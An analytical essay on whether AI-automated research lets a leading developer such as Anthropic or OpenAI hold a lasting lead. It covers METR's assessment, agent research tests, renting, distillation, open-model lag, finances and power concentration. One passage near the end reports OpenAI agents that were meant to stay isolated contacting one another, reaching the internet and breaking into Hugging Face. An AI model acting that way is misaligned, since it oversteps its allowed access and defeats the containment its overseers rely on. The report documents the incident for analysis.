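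OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met one of its goals by building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. If failed tasks are included, the share that agents finished without help must be even smaller. But an intervention could range from granting access to a file to rescuing a failing project, so the figure doesn't measure how much skilled human work the agents required. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

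### What outsiders found inside Anthropic

Both companies sell the systems they are measuring. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published the merged-code figure while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also argues for slowing AI development, and evidence of rapid automation both supports that argument and helps the share sale.

METR was able to check some of these claims for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that number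 very uncertain.

Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few contributions entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further.

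Employees using Anthropic's best internal model gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This could be compatible with METR's estimate. By the bottleneck formula, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. The employees may also have been wrong. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

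METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. So Anthropic does not always exaggerate in the figures it publishes.

Outsiders cannot check which kinds of work still slow Anthropic down, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's assessment, as the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next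 twelve months, but was not confident about this.

### Giving AI a real research question

In most tests of AI as a researcher, the AI tries to improve a score that a computer can calculate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test the other parts of research. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data.

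Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate allowance for chips, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the research. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

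The original authors nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started well, with ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but they gave up on good ideas too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests. With more than 100 hours left, it began to argue that no method of the kind it was looking for could work, which one human reviewer called "a huge leap".

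AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while the agents were still working. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but never started again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think reliable AI reviewers could provide a training signal for better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

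Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent failed in much the same way, though this time it used up its budget in just over two days.

Anthropic's figures for open-ended work look much better, but it uses "open-ended" for a different kind of problem. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended problems that staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours. Nobody had told Claude where to look, but anyone could see when the crashes stopped. Researchers often have no such signal and must judge for themselves when an answer is good enough.

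The test by Kirgis and colleagues covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. They had also spent months on their research, compared with the agents' six days. Several of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited what it could do in advanced AI research. They also acknowledge that AI companies may not need much open-ended research to make progress.

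Trehan and Chopra ran a similar test with older models. They used six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, plan experiments and judge the results, while Claude wrote and ran the code. Three of the four projects failed. In one, a training run reached a time limit with only 1% of its steps complete, so Claude replaced the proposed method with a simpler standard one. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The researchers still helped edit that paper and toned down its claims.

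The agents in the later test were much better at engineering than Trehan and Chopra's, but both groups showed poor judgement in designing experiments. Two small studies with different tasks cannot establish a trend. Chan and colleagues report that even in engineering, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

AI may be able to learn part of research taste. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and others as evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. A company could use such predictions to decide which experiments to run on its chips. Good predictions would not make a system a good researcher, though, since the agents in the NeurIPS test had promising ideas and still failed to develop them.

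### Who owns the judgement?

As long as human judgement is scarce, partial automation makes the best researchers more valuable. A researcher with excellent judgement who used to direct five people might now direct hundreds of agents, so each good decision affects far more work. The star salaries described in the previous section may partly reflect this. Companies that attract such people will have an advantage for as long as they keep them. A follower that hires a few of them and has enough chips can partly catch up.

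AI developers may be able to capture their researchers' judgement in models they own. Anthropic built its 129-moment test from records of its researchers' work, and a company could use similar records, including those of failed experiments, to train a model's research taste. The leading company would probably have more of these records because it runs more experiments. If its best researcher left, it would still have a model trained on years of that person's decisions.

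If AI eventually did all the research as well as the best people, rivals could no longer catch up by hiring. The advantage would pass to whoever owned the best models and the chips to run them. Departing staff would then limit a leader much less than they did in earlier industries. A few employees could still take a valuable method to a rival, but the rival would need a comparable AI workforce to keep up with the next improvement.

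A company might also choose to keep people involved, for instance to check that its AI systems are safe. These checks would limit the speed of research too. If human checks make up 5% of the original work, research can go at most 20 times as fast, while a rival that cuts them to 1% could go up to 100 times as fast. A cautious leader could lose its advantage to a less cautious follower, even if the leader had better models and just as many chips.

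## Could rivals keep up by copying or renting the leader's systems?

When a company sells access to its best model, its competitors may be among the buyers. If the model is good at AI research, a follower can rent it to build a better one. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks discussed earlier, has used this point to question whether recursive self-improvement would protect a lead at all.

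### One generation instead of three

Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8. A follower could rent GPT-8 and use it to build a next-generation model without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. The table uses assumed costs of $10 billion to develop each generation and $3 billion for the follower's rent.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
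| Developing generation 7 | $10 billion | 0 |
| Developing generation 8 | $10 billion | 0 |
| Renting generation 8 | 0 | $3 billion |
| Developing generation 9 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $30 billion | $13 billion |

In Whitfill's example, the follower ends up in front, which seems optimistic because the leader also has GPT-8 and had it first. The follower would also have to learn how to train a model as good as GPT-8, since renting a model doesn't reveal the methods behind it. GPT-8 could help the follower rediscover those methods, but this would use up some of the $17 billion saving. The argument is a better reason to expect followers to stay close than to overtake.

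Even if renting only kept a follower close to the leader, it would make a large difference. In the earlier example of two firms six months apart, with r equal to 2 and no copying, the leader's efficiency rose from 1.62 to 6.55 times the follower's in eighteen months. If the follower could instead rent as much research from the leader's AI as the leader does for itself, both firms would make the same research effort, and the follower would find improvements more easily because it is behind. In the growth equation, equal effort adds the same amount to each firm's A^β. With β at 0.5, A^β rises from 1 to 5.68 for the leader and from 0.78 to 5.46 for the follower. After eighteen months, the leader's efficiency is only 1.08 times the follower's.

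The result depends on when the leader starts selling each model. If it uses each model internally for six months before releasing it, a follower six months behind will have an equally good model by the release date. Renting then gives the follower no better researchers than its own model does, and the ratio rises to 6.55 as before.

### Holding back the best model

The leading company could protect its position by keeping its newest model for its own staff. If it let outsiders use the model, it could limit how much they used it, hide the reasoning behind the model's answers, or forbid customers to build competing systems.

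Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how a delay might work. Its engineers were using Claude Mythos Preview by April, when only selected organisations outside the company had access. The public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June. Two months may be as long as the gap between the leading companies, so a delay that long could remove much of the closest rivals' benefit from renting. Anthropic's stated reason for the delay was the risk of cyberattacks, though, and it has continued to sell its strongest models under restrictions. In September, it described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

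Fable 5 also had limits on helping build advanced language models, and at first users could not see when they applied. Willison (2026) quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would make the model less effective by methods such as modifying the user's prompt. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either complete a request or show users that it has been declined, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then decided to make the limits visible. Under the revised policy in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), such requests go to an Opus model instead.

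The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic said it was worried about accelerating AI development, while critics suspected it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Rivals face the same obstacle whatever Anthropic's motive was.

That obstacle was probably small. Fable 5 scored about 3 ECI points more than Claude Opus 4.8. If each point makes engineers 9% more productive, as estimated earlier, a rival's engineers would be about 30% more productive with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8. If a company couldn't rent any model and had to use the best open-weight one, 8 points behind, its engineers would be about half as productive as the leader's. The 9% estimate is probably too high, so both productivity gaps are probably smaller than these figures suggest.

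Losing access would matter far more if the lead were larger. With a 24-point lead, the same calculation gives an eightfold difference in productivity. Restricting access therefore does little to create a lead while several companies sell similar models, but it could help a company keep a large one.

Limiting how much customers can use the leader's model would make it harder for a rival to rent a whole workforce of AI researchers, but would do less to stop the rival from using the model for a few important decisions. The rival could run thousands of its own agents and ask the leader's model only which ten large experiments to run. If research taste is as valuable as the salaries of star researchers suggest, those few answers might be worth more than millions of lines of code.

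### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

OpenAI generally forbids customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. It had a chance to act against a rival in August 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, bought the programming tool Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor had long offered OpenAI's models to its users, so the purchase made an OpenAI customer part of a competing developer. Cursor had already released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI unit in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

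OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it planned to end Cursor's access to its models on November 12 and would supply no new ones before then. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and noted that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them.

OpenAI never carried out the plan. It extended access on the day of the deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, but the companies have said almost nothing about how the protections will work.

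OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent OpenAI space in its data centres. Anthropic already reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If these guesses are right, a leader that needs customers or chips may find it hard to refuse a rival for long.

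The cut-off would have been a weak test anyway, because Grok Build also offers other companies' models. Losing one supplier hardly hurts a rival if another sells something nearly as good. A cut-off would seriously hurt a rival only if all the leading developers refused to supply it, or if one that refused was well ahead of the rest.

### Training on the leader's answers

Developers that cannot buy access openly have reportedly used false accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October, the number of accused developers had grown to seven. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to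 Alibaba alone between May and July. AI News describes one developer that redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Most of these exchanges supplied training data, but Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to research model designs. If so, Alibaba was doing roughly what Whitfill described, using the leader's model to do research as well as to generate training examples.

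American security agencies make stronger claims than Anthropic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says it makes development much faster and cheaper. Both Anthropic and the American government have an interest in stopping Chinese competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

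The number of exchanges also does not show how much the data helped. Epoch AI tried to estimate this in April 2026. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into an existing model takes only about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. In the R1 experiments, smaller models trained on its outputs kept much of its ability on some tests and lost most of it on others:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
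|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation appears to save an enormous amount of compute on the MATH benchmark, where even the smallest model does well. On the GPQA benchmark, the saving appears to be only severalfold. Other evidence also suggests a severalfold gain across a broad range of skills. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation can account for at most a sixfold saving.

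Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy. Developers can tune distilled models to do well on particular tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are in general. To reason across many kinds of tasks, a model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error, so a follower still has to build training environments and pay for that training. Because distillation mainly helps a company catch up, a follower that wants to take the lead would do better to rent AI systems to do research than to train its own models on their answers.

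A model's hidden reasoning is especially good training data, because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. Companies have therefore started to protect it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 54% of attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra's in only 0.2%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards cut the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90–99%.

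These are the companies' own tests, and attackers can adapt, for example by choosing a different target. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes reports, based on anonymous sources, that both developers turned to Astra after Anthropic improved its defences. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. If it happened, Anthropic's safeguards protected Claude but did little to slow its rivals, which could learn from a similar model with weaker protection.

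### Copying methods and hiring people

A follower can also copy the leader's methods without using its model. Even the announcement of a breakthrough helps, because other researchers learn that the approach works. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved predictions of protein shapes. DeepMind had revealed only the general design, but a small academic team produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much training compute.

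Reasoning models spread even faster. GPT-4's abilities took more than a year to reach an open model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished its own work some time earlier, which would make the real lag longer than the public one.

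These cases involved one large idea that outsiders could identify. A company with millions of AI researchers might instead make thousands of small improvements and announce none of them. Outsiders would see a better model without knowing which changes had mattered.

Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method immediately might still need a three-month training run to use it. It would probably also have to run experiments to find out what works, as MiniMax and Zhipu's large spending on experiments suggests. The leader can copy too, especially from developers that publish their models. So even if AI methods spread more freely than chip makers' experience did, copying may leave the gap between firms about the same.

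Hiring has the same limitation. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral, but the richest developers also recruit from poorer rivals and universities.

Faster progress would also make researchers' knowledge go out of date sooner, so non-compete periods would protect a leader better. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a researcher who waited out a six-month non-compete would return with knowledge as outdated as five-year-old knowledge is now. Broad skills would last longer than knowledge of particular methods, but a follower most needs the leader's latest methods.

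### What a four-month lag would mean

The best measure of how well followers have kept up is the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier, which reflects everything their developers have invented, copied and distilled. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged three months. The May 2026 estimate was four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

More recent estimates cover particular skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 the best open model was as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. These longer lags don't show that open models are falling further behind overall, because the lag may always have been longer for these skills.

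A lag in months is also a poor measure of the distance to the best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched the Artificial Analysis score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 was 9 points ahead of both.

Open models have become much more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. A follower can run such a model on its own chips as an AI researcher, and the leader cannot switch it off. Any company with enough chips can therefore have AI researchers at least as good as the best open model.

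That minimum would be much less reassuring if progress accelerated. At ten times today's pace, a follower four months behind would lack progress that now takes forty months. Forty months before December 2026, the best model was GPT-4. The time lag would still be four months, but if the capability gap grew in proportion to the pace, it would rise from today's 8 points to 80, five times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

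To keep the capability gap the same size, the follower would have to cut its lag from four months to about twelve days. Whether it could depends on what causes the lag. Automated researchers might work out a rival's methods much faster, particularly if the follower could rent the leader's model. They would help less when an advance required a new three-month training run, during which the leader would make as much progress as it now makes in thirty months.

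A rival that stole the leader's model weights, the numbers that training produces, could close the gap at once. It could use the system without limits, though it would still need chips to run enough copies. The advantage would fade as the leader released better models. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a stolen model would be as outdated after three months as a thirty-month-old model is now, unless the rival had used it to make further improvements.

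## Would a capability lead become a lasting business advantage?

A company with the best AI model may earn very little from it. What it can charge depends on what else its customers could use, and rivals a few months behind usually offer something almost as good.

### What customers will pay for a better model

Suppose two AI developers, a leader with the better model and a follower, would each spend $10 on computing to do a task for which a human contractor would charge $120. The follower can cut its price to $10 without losing money. The leader can charge $10 plus the extra value of its model's work over the follower's, up to the contractor's $120.

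| | Value of leader's work | Value of follower's work | Leader's highest price | Leader's profit | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | $100 | $95 | $15 | $5 | $85 |
| Both models improve | $200 | $195 | $15 | $5 | $185 |
| Only the leader's model can do the task | $200 | 0 | $120 | $110 | $80 |

When both models improve, customers get the whole benefit and the leader's profit stays at $5. In the last row, the leader's model is no better than in the row above, but the leader makes 22 times as much profit because customers' only alternative is the contractor. The first two rows are an example of Bertrand competition, in which firms selling close substitutes undercut each other until prices are near their costs.

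The leader also needs time to collect the higher profit. If customers want ten million of these tasks a month, the leader makes $1.1 billion a month until the follower's model can do them too. A four-month lead is then worth $4.4 billion and a one-year lead $13.2 billion. If the model cost $10 billion to develop, only the one-year lead would recover that cost.

Self-improvement could raise profits by moving more tasks into the last row, unless the acceleration was confined to AI research.

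### Forces for and against monopoly

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought competition between AI developers was close to Bertrand competition, in which companies undercut each other until prices fall to marginal cost. Many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. In less than 18 months, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text with its GPT-4 models by 92% and made them more than three times as fast. New companies could still enter the market. xAI reached the top three in a popular ranking 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete.

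Korinek and Vipra doubted that the fierce competition and heavy losses among AI developers would last. Digital platforms went through years of both before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. AI developers have similarly large fixed costs, and these are growing much faster. If customers pay developers a total of $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year, six developers can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while the $60 billion only doubles, only four can. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or revenues would grow faster.

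A single model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so a large developer can spread its costs over more industries than a specialist can. Customers often stay with a product they know. Network effects are much weaker than on social media, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Data from users helps improve a model, but it is not the main source of the model's quality. Korinek and Vipra cite research by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such data can favour the company that is behind if each extra batch is worth much less than the last.

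They thought the remaining force toward monopoly, self-improvement, could produce a large one as long as further progress did not get difficult too quickly.

Even high market concentration would not prove that the leader could overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, as superstar firms did in other industries. A better test is whether a developer can keep its prices well above its costs.

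### Revenue and prices in 2026

The best evidence is the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
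| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.7 billion |

These figures are probably unaudited, because such a filing must include audited annual accounts but half-year accounts usually don't need an audit. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the loss is an accounting charge that arose because investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and the shares had risen in value.

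Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, for both research and serving customers, fell from twice its revenue in early 2025 to 55% of its revenue a year later. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic must therefore have been charging well above what it cost to run its models, so the 2024 description of prices as close to running costs no longer applies to it.

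A lead in overall capability does not explain this, because OpenAI led the ECI for most of that quarter. Anthropic was stronger in programming, which many businesses were willing to pay for. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, estimates that Anthropic had 54% of the market for AI coding in large companies. The note argues that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months, but that customers who have built Claude into their software development and compliance procedures find it hard to leave.

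A shortage of chips may also have kept prices up, because a rival whose data centres are already full cannot take many of Anthropic's customers by cutting its prices. If so, part of Anthropic's profit came from the shortage and would disappear once developers had enough chips to compete for every customer.

Anthropic's customers can reduce their spending quickly because most pay for what they use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some customers had already begun to worry about the cost. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an unnamed consultant said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and the head of a technology company said that some free models were as good.

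Growth slowed sharply soon afterwards. Revenue rose by about 145% between the first and second quarters of 2026 but by only 45% in the third, when it reached $16.8 billion. The $16.8 billion figure is an unaudited one from Bloomberg and is not in the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of some new Claude models and to the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out in September, so it could have affected only the last few weeks of the quarter. Seasonal habits may also have contributed.

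There are no comparable accounts for OpenAI, which has postponed its own share sale until 2027. Anthropic's profit therefore cannot show whether the whole industry has escaped price competition.

The number of leading developers has changed little since September 2024, when Korinek and Vipra ranked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Meta as the top five. All five were still releasing competitive models in 2026, and no other American company had joined them. Smaller developers fared worse. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024 and paid the company $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups. Chinese developers now provide much of the competition from cheaper models.

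So far, rising costs seem to have stopped new companies from joining the leaders without forcing any of the leaders out. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its compute costs, which suggests the market could support several large developers for now.

### From revenue to chips and back

A better model also helps a leader stay ahead by bringing in revenue and investment, which pay for the next model. When Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

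research feedback + effect of more training compute and data + effect of more research compute > 1

With research feedback at about 0.56, each ECI point would have to raise revenue by the 7% mentioned earlier if revenue paid only for training compute. If revenue also paid for research compute, and compute made up two-thirds of research effort, about 4% would be enough. Both thresholds assume that compute spending rises in proportion to revenue.

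Anthropic's best models improved by roughly 16 points in a year in which its revenue rose 14-fold and its compute spending rose 3.8-fold. Compounded, that is about 18% more revenue and 9% more compute spending per point. The comparison is crude, but taken literally, both rates are high enough for Anthropic's progress to accelerate by itself.

These estimates are probably much too high. Many businesses would have started using Claude in 2026 even if it had stopped improving, and a small company can multiply its sales in a way that a large one cannot. Some of the extra compute served customers and did nothing to improve the next model. The 0.56 for research feedback is probably also too high.

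Revenue did not limit Anthropic's compute in mid-2026. At the end of June, the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, mostly raised from investors. That would pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending. But Kahawatungu counts about $637 billion in compute contracts in the filing, and Mowshowitz puts total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure is more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If sales stopped growing, these commitments could use up the money for research.

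This loop is much like ordinary returns to scale, as in the earlier example of a carmaker using its profits to build a second plant. A rival with enough money can also build plants, and an AI developer can buy chips before it has customers. In October 2026, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion, and SpaceX had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Investors were willing to pay for both companies' chips even though the companies' models were behind the leaders'.

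Self-improvement could make the loop much harder for a rival to match. A carmaker's dollar buys the same plant as its competitor's, but if an AI developer's own systems had made its software twice as efficient, each dollar it spent on chips would buy twice as much effective compute as a rival's. Its better model could then do work that no other model could, so the developer could charge more and buy still more chips. A follower would struggle to keep up on investors' money alone, because it would have to spend twice as much as the leader just to stop the gap from growing.

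Anthropic appears to be counting on something like this. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop" through recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This is evidence of what Anthropic believes, not of whether the plan will work.

Some of a leader's revenue also goes to its competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and develop models of their own. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google by 2033. If chips remain scarce, these suppliers can raise their prices, take much of the profit from the leader's better model and spend it on their own competing models.

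### What could interrupt a lead

A shortage of chips or electricity would slow the leader, but it could slow its rivals more. Developers that signed long contracts early have a claim on capacity that later buyers cannot get. Local opposition is already blocking some construction in the United States. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that the projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. That is much less than Anthropic alone has promised to spend, so opposition does not yet seriously limit the industry. It could still matter to a company whose next model depends on one site.

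Investors could also lose confidence. In October 2026, some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after seeing some of its financial results. A general loss of confidence would most hurt developers that still depend on outside money. It might leave a profitable leader with fewer competitors, which is how many platform markets ended up with one or two firms.

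A leader might also choose to slow down. Amodei has called for slower development of advanced models, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but wants any further restraint to apply to the whole industry. A company with a two-month lead would lose it by pausing for two months while its rivals kept working. If progress sped up, a pause of the same length would lose the company more ground.

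Safety problems may force the company to limit its use of AI in research. In its filing, Anthropic warns that using AI to speed up its research could improve its models faster than it can develop safeguards for them. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation contacted one another, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an incident like this, a developer might have to stop using its best system for research until it understood what had gone wrong. A company that relied heavily on AI researchers would lose far more from stopping than one that still relied on people.

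Competition law is poorly suited to stopping a leader that gets ahead through its own research. American law allows a company to become dominant by making a better product. Regulators can block mergers and punish unfair treatment of customers or rivals, but Korinek and Vipra warn that acting after the harm is done is often too late in digital markets. They propose measures aimed at the feedback loop, such as requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders early access to their best tools, so that followers could benefit from the leader's progress while it still mattered.

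These measures could conflict with safety. A government that thought a model was dangerous would not want its developer to share it widely, and Korinek and Vipra accept that safety would then have to come before competition. An agreement between rivals to slow down might also break laws against collusion, unless governments approved it.

Governments can act faster when they see a threat to national security. Cunningham and colleagues cite the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos as a reason to take political barriers more seriously, since the administration had previously preferred to leave AI companies alone. But a developer barred from selling its newest model can still use it for research, although it loses revenue and can buy fewer chips. To interrupt self-improvement, a government would also have to know and control what happens inside the company.

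Rules that apply in only one country would slow all of its developers and help their foreign competitors. This makes governments reluctant to impose strict limits, especially if they think a temporary lead could become permanent.

### Power beyond the market

A large enough lead could bring political or military power as well as profit. Cunningham and colleagues ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the American government having far better AI than anyone else. Chan and colleagues argue that the usual checks on companies and governments work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. A state might turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. A company with secret access to a very capable system might use it to influence its regulators. A government that had automated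 much of its work would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize more power.

Who controls an AI company would then matter even to people who had never been its customers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose most of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These arrangements could stop investors from forcing the company to put profit first, but they depend heavily on a few people.

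The main counterargument is that the technology would spread. If rivals and other governments had similar systems within a few months, none could dominate for long. Chan and colleagues also note that some advances might help defenders more than attackers, and that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking well before everything else, which would give others time to respond. New weapons would still require factories, materials and tests.

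The spread of AI capabilities to rivals limits a leading company's profits more than its power. A company needs months or years of sales to recover the cost of a model, so a rival that catches up quickly can take away most of the leader's commercial advantage. But a cyberattack that exploited the lead might take only days, and the damage could remain after everyone else had the same technology.
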